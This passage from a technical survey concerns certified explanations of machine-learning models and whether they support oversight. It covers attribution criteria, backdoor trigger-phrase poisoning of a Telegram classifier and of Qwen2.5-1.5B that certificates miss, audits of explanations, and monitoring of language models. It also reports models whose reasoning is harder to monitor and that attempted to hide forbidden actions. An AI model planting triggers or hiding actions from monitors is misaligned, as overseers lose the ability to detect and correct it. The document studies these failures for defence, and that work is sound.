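|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 1 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 7 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 6 | 19 |

A different attribution scores best on each criterion. The one with perfect infidelity exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but keeping only its top two features gives a score of just 1 out of 20. Adding a feature never lowers the model's score, so the example does not rely on erratic behavior. The numbers in the table are already exact, so certifying them would not resolve the disagreement between the criteria.

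Shanklin and colleagues trace such disagreements to three choices: which inputs to compare with the original, what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. Fidelity and sufficiency certificates involve the same choices. The main difference is that most criteria average the results, while a certificate usually takes the worst case.

Shanklin and colleagues apply this analysis to the notices American lenders send to tell applicants why they were refused. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed selecting the reasons by Shapley value, using an approved applicant's profile as the baseline. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4 to the applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The Shapley method splits the joint effect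 evenly, giving 2 to each factor in the pair, so a notice with two reasons will name missed payments and inquiries.

Correcting either of the two unnamed factors would lower the risk score by 4, more than correcting either named one. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone can also fail. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so this method attributes none of the penalty to either factor. A certificate could guarantee that the Shapley values are correct and stable without showing that they are the right basis for the notice.

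### Retraining and collinear features

A different obstacle arises when features are collinear, meaning that they are strongly correlated and carry much the same information. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of such features can have all three of these properties:

- *Faithful:* it orders the features as the model's own importance scores do.
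- *Stable:* it stays the same when someone retrains the model with a different random seed.
- *Complete:* it puts every pair of features in order, without ties.

The proof starts with two collinear features, which equally good models can rank in opposite orders. A complete ranking has to put one of the features first, and a stable ranking puts the same one first for both models. That ranking contradicts one of the models, so it isn't faithful. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments.

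They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. In lending data, for example, annual income and debt-to-income ratio are strongly correlated, and retraining the same model can change which of them SHAP ranks first about half the time. By their basic formula, whichever of two correlated features a gradient-boosted tree model happens to use first gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times the importance of the other, where ρ is their correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, the first feature gets 5.3 times the importance of the second, even though the two are nearly interchangeable.

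The certificates in this field guarantee that an explanation is stable when the input to a fixed model changes, which is unrelated to stability under retraining. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are equal throughout the training data. A model with score x₁ then fits the data as well as a model with score x₂, and training might produce either. Both models are linear, so their gradients are constant and each explanation has an unlimited certified radius. Retraining can still change the explanation from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Conversely, if training always produced the same curved model, its explanations would stay the same after retraining but still change with the input.

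The theorem also concerns global importance, such as the average size of a feature's SHAP value over a whole dataset, while the certificates concern local explanations. In the example with x₁ and x₂, both the global and the local explanations change.

Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the importance scores of many retrained models. With at least 25 models, the ranking of a pair flips less than 1% of the time, and features that play equal roles are tied. This gives up completeness, which seems reasonable because nothing in the data justifies ranking one of the tied features first. But averaging, like smoothing, raises the question of which model the explanation describes. In the example, the average attribution of (0.5, 0.5) is correct for the average of the two models but wrong for each of them, so a lender who uses only one of the models should not present the tie as its reason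 for a decision.

An explanation can also change when neither the input nor the model does, because LIME and SHAP usually rely on random samples. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) ran each method 50 times on the same inputs and counted how many of the top features had clearly separate scores. For a random forest, SHAP did at least as well as LIME on 74% to 100% of inputs, depending on the dataset. The constant explainer would also get a perfect result on this test if its scores differ from each other. To interpret a claim that an explanation is "stable", a reader therefore needs to know what changed in the test: the input, the random samples, the training seed or the training data.

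### Can certified predictions replace certified explanations?

Methods for certifying predictions are much more developed than methods for certifying explanations, but Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) proved in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* that a large class of checks on predictions cannot certify explanations. They call these checks prediction-side certificates and define them as any quantity that depends only on the joint distribution of the inputs, the correct labels and the model's outputs on the certification data. Two examples are accuracy and calibration (whether predictions made with, say, 80% confidence are right 80% of the time).

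The theorem states that two models can have the same prediction-side certificates even when their explanations differ by almost any chosen amount and their accuracy after the data shift differs by any chosen amount below 50 percentage points. The proof uses a feature v that is zero in all the certification data. One model does not use v. The other is identical except that it gives v a weight W, which adds Wv to its score.

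Wv is always zero on the certification data, so the two models' outputs are identical, and so is every quantity computed from them. But the models' gradients differ by W in the entry for v, and a larger W makes the explanations differ more. If v becomes active after deployment, the second model's score shifts by W, which can flip its predictions. The feature v could be a sensor channel that reads zero in normal conditions, or a trigger phrase that an attacker has planted in the training data to control the model later.

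Shakhovska and colleagues checked the construction on an artificial classification problem with a hidden weight of 8. Before the shift, the two models had the same accuracy (82.4%) and calibration error, and the largest difference between their outputs was exactly zero. After the hidden feature became active, the first model's accuracy was still 82%, while the second's fell to 41%. When they let the hidden feature vary slightly in the certification data, the two models' prediction-side measures remained close, but their explanations remained far apart.

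Shakhovska and colleagues call the explanation measure in this theorem "fidelity", but it compares the model's gradients with those of a trusted reference model, here the one without the hidden weight. The compromised model's gradient is perfectly faithful to that model, which is why it reveals the hidden weight. Without a reference, an auditor would have to recognise the weight as suspicious.

Many explanations would not show the hidden weight. For a linear model, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between the feature's value and its average. If the feature is always zero, its SHAP value is zero, however large the weight. The theorem shows that checking predictions is not enough to detect this kind of failure, but explanations computed on the same data can also miss it.

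### Coverage and explanation drift on text data

Shakhovska and colleagues also measured how predictions and explanations deteriorate on real text. They trained classifiers to predict which of 30,066 messages from Telegram channels about war people would forward most, and which of 36,642 Reddit posts about climate would get the most upvotes. For predictions, they measured coverage, the rate at which the label sets produced by conformal prediction include the correct label. Conformal prediction makes these sets large enough to reach a chosen rate, here 90%. For explanations, they measured drift, the distance between the model's overall profile of feature importance and a reference profile. They required coverage of at least 0.88 and drift of at most 0.20.

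| Data | Period tested | Training examples | Coverage | Accuracy | Explanation drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telegram | January 2026 | 4,000 | 0.95 | 87% | 0.13 |
| Telegram | January 2026 | 300 | 0.91 | 72% | 0.33 |
| Telegram | May 2026 | 4,000 | 0.81 | 66% | 0.13 |
| Reddit | 2019 | 4,000 | 0.96 | 85% | 0.12 |
| Reddit | 2019 | 300 | 0.91 | 67% | 0.32 |
| Reddit | 2023 | 4,000 | 0.84 | 66% | 0.12 |

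Shakhovska and colleagues trained the Telegram models on messages from January 2026 and the Reddit models on posts from 2019. When they tested the models on data from later periods, coverage fell below its limit but drift did not change. When they used only 300 training examples, drift exceeded its limit but coverage still met its own. They conclude that each certificate detects a failure that the other misses.

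This is true of the two measures they chose, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The drift depends only on the trained model's weights, so it is the same whether the model is tested on messages from January or May. Accuracy, another prediction-side measure, would have revealed a problem: with 300 examples, it fell by about 14 percentage points on Telegram and 18 on Reddit. Coverage did not reveal the problem because conformal prediction compensates for a worse model by returning larger sets of labels.

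An attack on the Telegram classifier comes closer to the theorem. Shakhovska and colleagues inserted a rare phrase into some of the training messages labelled as heavily forwarded, then added the same phrase to other messages at test time. With the phrase in 80% of those training messages, the classifier labelled 88% of the altered test messages as heavily forwarded, up from 28% without the attack. Coverage stayed at 0.90, and accuracy on data containing the phrase rose from 73% to 89%, because the phrase made the task easier. The only warning sign was a rise in explanation drift from 0.10 to 0.18. This was still below their limit of 0.20, so the poisoned model would have passed the explanation certificate as well. With the phrase in 15% of those training messages, the attack succeeded 66% of the time, and drift rose only from 0.098 to 0.105.

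A similar attack on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, succeeded 99% of the time once the trigger phrase was in 20% of one class's training messages. Coverage on clean messages remained between 0.88 and 0.90. The explanations, also computed on clean messages, showed no trace of the trigger. Shakhovska and colleagues report this as a limit of their method.

### Does the theorem cover certified robustness?

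Certified adversarial robustness does not meet Shakhovska and colleagues' own definition of a prediction-side certificate, although they list it among the guarantees their theorem covers. A prediction-side certificate depends only on the model's outputs on the certification data, while a robustness certificate covers every point in a ball around each input. Some of those points have a nonzero value for the hidden feature, even if no input in the data does.

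For a linear model with two classes, the certified l2 radius at an input is the margin divided by the length of the weights. A model with a margin of 1 and weights of length 1 therefore has a radius of 1. A copy with an added hidden weight of 3 has the same margin at that input, but its weights have length √(1 + 9) = 3.16, so its radius is only 0.32. The certified radius therefore differs between these two models, even though they agree on all the certification data.

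The hidden weight W multiplies the certified radius by w/√(w² + W²), where w is the length of the other weights. For linear models, Shakhovska and colleagues' fidelity measure shrinks by exactly the same factor. In their artificial problem, fidelity fell from 1 to 0.19. The certified radius of every test input would also have shrunk by 81%, so a standard robustness certificate would have exposed the compromised model.

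One could object that this certificate uses the model's weights, which are structural information rather than prediction behaviour. Randomized smoothing avoids this objection because it uses only the model's predictions. With noise of standard deviation 0.5, the original model would assign the original class to 97.7% of noisy copies, and the compromised model to 73.6%. These shares give the same radii as before, 1 and 0.32, and a few hundred queries would be enough to distinguish the models.

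This matters for people who can query a model but not inspect it, such as customers of a commercial service. Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that certifying a model against such failures then requires access to its internals. Their theorem supports this only for auditors who restrict themselves to inputs like those in the certification data. An auditor who is free to choose the inputs can switch the hidden feature on.

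That assumes the auditor's search includes the feature. If the ball covers only changes to the other features, both models have a radius of 1 and the certificate can't distinguish them. This is usually the case with a trigger phrase, because a certificate for small changes to a text's existing words doesn't cover adding an unknown phrase, and there are far too many possible phrases to try. The feature's units also matter. A hidden weight of 0.1 lowers the radius only from 1 to 0.995, but if the feature can reach 20 in deployment, it can move the score by 2. The gradient would also look almost unchanged, so the weight would be hard to notice from either certificate.

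Certified robustness can't replace certified explanations, because two models can assign the same class to every input and still have different gradients. Suppose two models have the scores x₁ and x₁e^(3x₂), and the sign of the score decides the class. The exponential is always positive, so the models always agree on the class. An exact verifier would find the same radius for both at every input, and randomized smoothing would collect the same votes. (A margin certificate could give the second model a smaller radius, but only because its bound is looser.) But at (1, 0) the gradients are (1, 0) and (1, 3), so a gradient explanation would give x₂ no weight in the first model and more weight than x₁ in the second.

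In this case, the explanation is more likely to mislead readers than the robustness certificate is. The second gradient makes feature 2 look three times as important as feature 1, which is correct for the score, but feature 2 has no influence on the class at any input. A certificate for that gradient, however large its radius, should be labeled as applying to the score, because a reader who wants to know why the model chose the class would otherwise draw the wrong conclusion.

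## Whether certified explanations can be relied on for oversight

A regulator, a hospital's safety officer or a developer's monitoring team may use explanations to decide whether to trust, correct or stop a model. These explanations have to be faithful on the inputs that matter, including rare ones where a failure would do serious harm. They also have to describe the model actually in use and remain reliable even if the provider, or the model itself, has a reason to mislead.

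Of the certificates described so far, those for fidelity and sufficiency partly address faithfulness, while those for stability don't address it. Each certificate is also issued for a particular input, so one for a typical loan application gives no information about an unusual application outside the certified region.

The mathematics mostly does not establish whether a certified explanation describes the model in use. A certificate applies to one exact set of weights, but providers update and compress their models. The gradient intervals of Wicker and colleagues allow for small weight changes, but no certificate shows that the certified weights produced a particular decision. For models that customers cannot inspect, Shakhovska and colleagues recommend certifying them in a setting with access to the internals, for example through weight escrow, secure hardware or agreements with outside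 evaluators. Such arrangements could also establish which weights are in use.

Protection against a misleading provider is the hardest to get. The provider controls both the model and the software that explains it, and can supply explanations that make the model look better than it is. A certificate helps against this only if the overseer can recompute it or check the proof.

### Auditing from decisions and explanations alone

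*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies an auditor who sees only a random sample of cases, with the model's decision and an explanation for each. The auditor might be a group of job applicants who pool what a company sent them.

In this framework, an explanation consists of a region around the input and a simple classifier that is supposed to match the model there. The explanation's local error is the share of real cases in the region on which the classifier and the model disagree. The auditor sets a limit γ on the local error, such as 10%, and tries to estimate how many explanations exceed it.

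The obvious method is to split the cases in two and use one half to check the explanations of the other half. This works if each region contains enough other cases. Let λ be the share of the population in the smallest region. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the method needs about

1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

cases. Here ε₁ is the relative error the auditor will accept in the limit γ, and ε₂ is the error the auditor will accept in the final estimate. If γ, ε₁ and ε₂ are all 0.1, the second term is 10,000/λ, which comes to a million cases even when every region holds at least 1% of the population.

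A better auditing method would not remove the dependence on λ. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that, for any auditing method and almost any continuous data distribution, there is a model with explanations for which the method gives an inaccurate estimate at least a third of the time, unless the number of cases grows almost in proportion to 1/λ. Their proof uses very simple explanations, each describing a box in which the model supposedly always gives the same answer. They choose the model at random so that a handful of cases from any one box reveals nothing about how common the errors are. Many honest providers would be easier to audit, but the worst case is the relevant one if the provider may want to mislead.

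With many features, λ can become extremely small. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* gives an example with data on three concentric spheres of similar size, where the model assigns one class to the middle sphere and the other class to the inner and outer ones. A linear explanation for a point on the outer sphere, valid within some ball, is either wrong on at least a sixth of the cases in that ball or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of features. This is because the spheres curve too much in a large ball for a flat boundary to separate them. The limit on coverage is one case in 19,683 for 10 features and about one in 1.2 billion for 20.

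Real data need not be this difficult. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg did not measure λ for image classifiers, but argue from how researchers use saliency maps. People judge such a map by how well it suits one photograph, they point out, and would hardly expect the linear classifier it implies to work on another. The argument is even stronger for certified radii. Rounding the colour values of a resized photograph moves it farther than any radius tested for the pixel-level certificates, so an auditor should not expect to find a second real photograph within such a radius.

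The framework already assumes that the provider discloses the region for each explanation. Without a region, the auditor has nothing to check. SHAP does not fit the framework because its attributions come with neither a region nor a local classifier. The trust regions of Dhurandhar and colleagues would supply what is missing. But disclosure alone does not make the audit practical, because the auditor still has to wait for real cases to fall in each region.

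Disclosure helps much more if the auditor can choose the queries. An auditor who can submit invented job applications can draw them from inside the disclosed region. By the formula of Havasi and colleagues, 459 matches in a row then give 99% confidence that the explanation holds on at least 99% of the region's volume, however small the region is. The remaining 1% of the volume could still contain many real applicants. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors need more access, perhaps to the full model or its training data. Letting auditors choose queries requires less access than that and still removes the dependence on λ, provided that the auditor gets answers from the same model as everyone else.

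| Access | What the overseer can check | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions and explanations for real cases | Local error, where regions hold enough cases | Regions are often far too small |
| Answers to chosen queries | Sampled fidelity, stability rates, smoothing certificates for predictions | Results are statistical, and the answers must come from the deployed model |
| The model's weights | Proofs of robustness, fidelity and sufficiency, and gradient intervals | Proofs are feasible only for small networks |

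An auditor with only real cases should also report how many explanations had too few cases nearby to check. Because λ describes the smallest region, a few tiny regions can make the number of cases required in theory enormous even when most explanations are easy to check. An explanation that passes can still mislead in some other way, so Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg treat a successful audit as necessary for trust but not sufficient.

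Honest explanations can make it easier to audit the model itself. In the experiments in *XAudit* (2022), every type of explanation tested significantly reduced the average number of queries an auditor needed. The worst-case results were much less encouraging, and the analysis leaves incorrect explanations to future work.

### Explanations from an untrusted prover

Another approach is to design the explanation for a reader who doesn't trust its source. In a prover-verifier game, one network selects evidence and another decides whether the evidence is convincing. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2026) applies this to image classification. A separate, fixed network first converts each image into scores for a list of concepts. For photographs, the concepts come from a vocabulary of 10,000 drawn from image captions. A prover called Merlin selects 32 of the concepts, and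 a verifier called Arthur has to name the class from those alone or abstain. During training, a second prover called Morgana selects concepts from the same image to try to push Arthur into a wrong answer.

Without Morgana, Merlin and Arthur could settle on a private code. Suppose Merlin selected "sky" for every photograph of a boat, and Arthur answered "boat" whenever he received "sky". They would classify every boat correctly, but the explanation would be worthless. Morgana could exploit this code by selecting "sky" in a photograph of a bird, which Arthur would then classify as a boat. Training penalises Arthur for this mistake, so he learns to accept only concepts that distinguish boats from other classes.

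Turan and colleagues report completeness and soundness. Completeness is the share of images that Arthur classifies correctly from Merlin's selection. Soundness is the share for which Arthur gives the right class or abstains when given Morgana's selection. Both terms have different meanings in formal verification.

| Data | Completeness | Soundness | Accuracy of an ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
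| CIFAR-100 | 83.3% | 99.99% | 81.5% |
| ImageNet | 67.0% | 99.94% | 76.0% |
| COCOLogic (photographs classified by logical rules) | 75.4% | 97.9% | 65.8% |

An earlier version of the game that selected pixels had a completeness of only 15% on CIFAR-100 and 35% on ImageNet. The comparison with ordinary networks is less clear, because the concept scores come from CLIP, a large model trained on captioned images.

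The theoretical guarantee concerns precision, the probability that another image with the same selected concepts, at the same values, has the same label. For two classes, let ε_c be the share of images that Arthur gets wrong with Merlin's selection, and ε_s the share on which Morgana makes Arthur name the wrong class, each taken for the worse of the two classes. Precision is then at least

1 − ε_c − kε_s / (1 − ε_c + kε_s/B),

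where B measures how unequal the classes are in size. The factor k is large if Morgana searches less effectively than Merlin, or if the same features can be concentrated in a few images of one class and spread over many images of the other.

The guarantee depends heavily on k. With ε_c = 0.05, ε_s = 0.01 and equal classes, the guaranteed precision is 94% for k = 1. It falls to 70% for k = 32, which the theory allows with 32 selected concepts even if Morgana searches as well as Merlin. If Morgana is only a tenth as successful as Merlin, k rises to 320 and the guarantee falls to 18%. The quantities that determine k cannot in general be estimated from data. Turan and colleagues present the theory as motivation for the design and don't compute the bound for any of their models. The measured soundness also applies only to the Morgana they trained, so, as with any failed attack, a stronger opponent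 might do better.

Turan and colleagues state that the guarantee is not causal. The selected concepts carry information about the label, but so does a shortcut in the data. In one experiment, computer-generated training images linked classes to irrelevant attributes, such as grey cubes. The system classified 99.4% of images correctly when the shortcut was present and 94.2% when it was absent. This gap was 5.2 percentage points, compared with 3.7 for a similar network trained without the game. Once 1% of the training images lacked the shortcut, the gap fell to 2.3 points, compared with 4.3 for the other network. The game therefore helps remove a shortcut when some of the training data lack it, but can't detect one that is present in all the data.

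The game also produces a new classifier rather than explaining an existing one. If a provider deployed this classifier, Merlin's selection would show an overseer all the evidence Arthur received, which most attributions don't do. But the network that scores the concepts is outside the game. If its score for "metal" responds to bright lighting, the explanation will contain the wrong word, and neither completeness nor soundness will reveal the error.

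### Circuits that survive changes to the data

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain a network's internal parts, often by looking for a circuit, a small subnetwork responsible for a particular behaviour. They collect examples of the behaviour and search for the components that preserve the model's output on them. The circuit they find can depend heavily on the choice of examples.

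Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Certified Circuits* with a version of randomized smoothing. They delete each example with probability p, run the search on what remains, and repeat this 1,000 times. They certify a component as part of the circuit if it appears in more than a share τ of the runs, and as outside the circuit if it is missing from more than a share τ. They abstain on all other components and leave them out of the circuit.

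The certificate covers up to r edits to the dataset, where each edit adds, removes or replaces one example. With probability at least p^r, the random deletions remove every example that differs between the two datasets, which leaves identical data. A component's share of the runs can therefore change by at most 1 − p^r. If it was above τ, it stays above one half for

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p

edits, rounded down. The default for images, p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, gives r = 1. Raising τ can't improve this, because even τ = 1 gives only 1.36 before rounding. To certify five edits, each run has to delete at least 87% of the examples on average, which works only if the dataset is large. Anani and colleagues report radii of up to 59 for larger datasets.

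The published theorem states that a certified component keeps its status for every dataset within the radius, but this argument shows only that the component stays in a majority of runs. Suppose the search always includes a component unless one odd example is present. Without that example, the component appears in every run and is certified. Adding the example is a single edit, but it cuts the component's share of runs to 60%. That is still a majority, but it is below the 95% threshold, so the component drops out of the circuit.

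In tests on 100 ImageNet classes with ResNet-101, the certified circuits kept 34% of the network's channels and recognised 95% of the images of their class. At their best, the uncertified circuits used 70% of the channels and recognised 83% of the images. The only language model tested was GPT-2 Small, from 2019. On three simple text tasks, its certified circuits kept perfect accuracy with 38% to 75% fewer connections than the uncertified ones. Certification took only about 2.4 times as long as a single search, because the runs can share most of the computation.

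These accuracies do not show that a circuit behaves like the model. Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit that always output "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. On ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs, the full network classified 7% correctly and the certified circuits 94%. An overseer who wanted to know why the network fails on these photographs would be studying a circuit that classifies most of them correctly.

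### Circuits that provably match the model

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, certify the match between circuit and model directly. They require that

‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ

for every input z in a set of small balls around chosen examples, where f_G is the full network, f_C is the circuit and δ is a tolerance. This is a fidelity certificate with a subnetwork as the explanation. To check it, they join the network and a copy of the circuit at the input, then ask a standard verifier to bound the difference between the outputs. The search starts with the whole network and removes one component at a time, as long as the verifier can still prove the match.

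They compared this with the same search using sampled inputs instead of proofs, with 100 circuits for each dataset:

| Data | Sampled circuits that matched throughout the region | Average size, sampled | Average size, proved | Time per proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 16.5 filters | 19.2 filters | 50 minutes |
| MNIST digits | 19.2% | 12.6 neurons | 15.8 neurons | 10 minutes |
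| GTSRB traffic signs | 27.6% | 28.9 filters | 29.6 filters | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5% | 5.8 filters | 6.8 filters | 3 minutes |

The proved circuits matched in every case, as their proofs guarantee. Most of the sampled circuits failed, and the proved circuits were only slightly larger. However, sampling took less than a second per circuit.

A circuit's behaviour also depends on what replaces the removed components. Researchers usually set them to zero or an average value, much like choosing a baseline for an attribution. Hadad and colleagues can instead prove that the circuit's output stays close to the model's for every combination of values those components could take in a region. Only 33% to 63% of the circuits found with fixed replacements passed this test.

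Even an exact match between a circuit and a network does not identify the network's mechanism. Hadad and colleagues give an example of a network that combines six yes/no components by exclusive or, which is true when an odd number of them are true. The output always equals the second input feature, x₂. One component computes x₂ by itself. Two others compute x₁ and the exclusive or of x₁ and x₂, which combine to give x₂. These two circuits have no component in common, but both match the network exactly, and removing any component from either would break the match.

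The method relies on verifiers, so it has the same scaling limits as other formal proofs. All the tested networks were small vision models of the kind used in verification competitions, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers are limited for state-of-the-art models.

### Labels for individual neurons

Another common kind of explanation labels a neuron with a concept, such as "lung opacity" in a network that reads chest X-rays. Researchers run the network on a set of images and choose the concept whose presence best matches the neuron's activity. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) bounds the error that comes from using a limited set of images.

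If the measure of similarity is accuracy, the share of images on which neuron and concept agree, then with probability at least 1 − δ every measured similarity is within

√(log(2|C|/δ) / 2n)

of its true value. Here n is the number of images and |C| is the number of candidate concepts. For 10,000 images, 1,000 concepts and δ = 0.05, this is 0.023, so the chosen concept is within 0.046 of the best candidate.

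The guarantee for accuracy is well defined, but accuracy is a weak test of an explanation when the neuron is rarely active. If a neuron is active on 5% of images, a concept that never occurs agrees with it on 95% of them. In one of Yan and colleagues' simulations, a concept that accounts for 60% of the neuron's activity agrees with it on 96% of images, and the guarantee is too loose to distinguish the two concepts. Intersection over union, which ignores images where the neuron is inactive and the concept is absent, distinguishes them easily, with values of 0 and 0.43 and a sampling error of about 0.1 for each. Accuracy converged fastest in the simulations, but that alone doesn't make it the best measure to use.

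The guarantee also compares the chosen label only with other candidate labels. Yan and colleagues give the example of a neuron labelled "lung opacity" that actually responds to markings specific to one hospital. If no candidate label describes those markings, "lung opacity" could be the best available label and satisfy the bound.

To assess stability, Yan and colleagues draw 100 new datasets from the original images, with replacement, and collect the most frequent labels until they account for at least 95 of the 100 results. Their theorem gives a minimum probability that this set contains the right label, assuming that the right label is among the candidates and beats the others by a fixed margin. However, the proof treats the 100 datasets as independent samples of the population. They all come from the same images, so if those images are misleading, all 100 results can be wrong. The procedure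 is still useful for showing how sensitive a label is to the sample. On ResNet-50, the older method NetDissect gave more consistent and concrete labels than CLIP-Dissect, which sometimes chose words like "bibliographic".

### How developers use explanations for oversight now

Developers of large language models increasingly use explanations to monitor their models and investigate incidents. According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Anthropic's interpretability team used to work mainly towards a full understanding of neural networks, and now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) had announced a similar change at Google DeepMind, from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly.

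One reason for Anthropic's change is that a model's written reasoning is becoming less useful as an explanation. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Overseers who read only what a model writes could miss more of what it does. Anthropic's team is working on monitors that inspect the model's internal activity instead. It also investigates the causes of unwanted behaviour, which has included cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions.

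The Jacobian lens, a tool developed by Anthropic's researchers, lists the concepts a language model represents at its intermediate layers. It averages gradients over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by grouping similar internal states, averaging each group separately, and giving little weight to groups that produce poor results. In their evaluations, the new version more reliably found the intermediate concepts the model used in its reasoning. This is evidence that the tool works on the cases tested, but it isn't a certificate. Although the averaging resembles SmoothGrad, the smoothing theorems don't apply, because they require random noise of a known distribution around a given input.

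No tool that developers use to oversee large language models appears to have a certificate of the kinds described here. The closest result for a language model's internal parts is for GPT-2 Small, and it covers changes to a set of example prompts, not a monitor's accuracy. An overseer could compute stability rates for highlighted words on a much larger model, because doing so requires only queries. But the rates would measure whether a prediction survives when hidden words are restored, not whether the model is concealing something.

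The European Union's AI Act makes both oversight and explanation legal duties for some systems. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes interpreting the output correctly, stopping the system and staying aware of the risk of over-relying on it. Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions, for example on hiring or credit, a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Neither article sets a test for faithfulness or requires a certificate, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg warn that an explanation required by law is useless if nobody can verify it. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied both articles from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, until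 as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, so the date in force may have changed.

### Whether partial guarantees help or mislead

The case for partial guarantees is that the alternative is usually an explanation with no guarantee. On each of the four datasets, more than half of the circuits that Hadad and colleagues found by sampling failed somewhere in the region, even though they had looked correct on every input tried. An overseer who insisted on proof would have avoided those circuits. A certificate is also much easier to refute than a heat map that merely looks plausible, because it is a definite claim that a single counterexample inside the stated region can disprove.

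Overseers can also combine a narrow guarantee with a check on whether it still applies. Shakhovska and colleagues built a monitor that checks for signs that incoming data have shifted from the conditions of certification. It works without correct labels, and using it to decide when the model should withhold an answer cut errors by 28%. An overseer could use such a monitor to decide when to stop relying on an old certificate, though it doesn't make the explanation more faithful.

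The case against relying on certified explanations is that readers may remember the word "certified" and forget the conditions. Anani and colleagues themselves warn that people could mistake these explanations for complete accounts of a model's behaviour. This is plausible, but they did not test it on readers. Shakhovska and colleagues raise a related concern, that a convincing explanation can make a wrong answer seem trustworthy when a person most needs a warning.

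An explainer that ignores the model gets a perfect stability certificate, so a provider who competes on certified radius has an incentive to make explanations less informative. Certificates also depend on proofs that few overseers will check, and several of the published proofs discussed here contain errors that make the guarantee look stronger than it is.

How much harm this does depends on what the overseer uses the certificate for. A failed check helps an overseer decide whether to reject an explanation, because a counterexample is a fact about the model whatever the provider intended. But approving a model requires evidence about the inputs it will receive and the ways it might fail, and a successful check in a small region provides very little of that. For models that could do serious harm, certified explanations are currently a reasonable aid to finding problems but a poor basis for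 approval.
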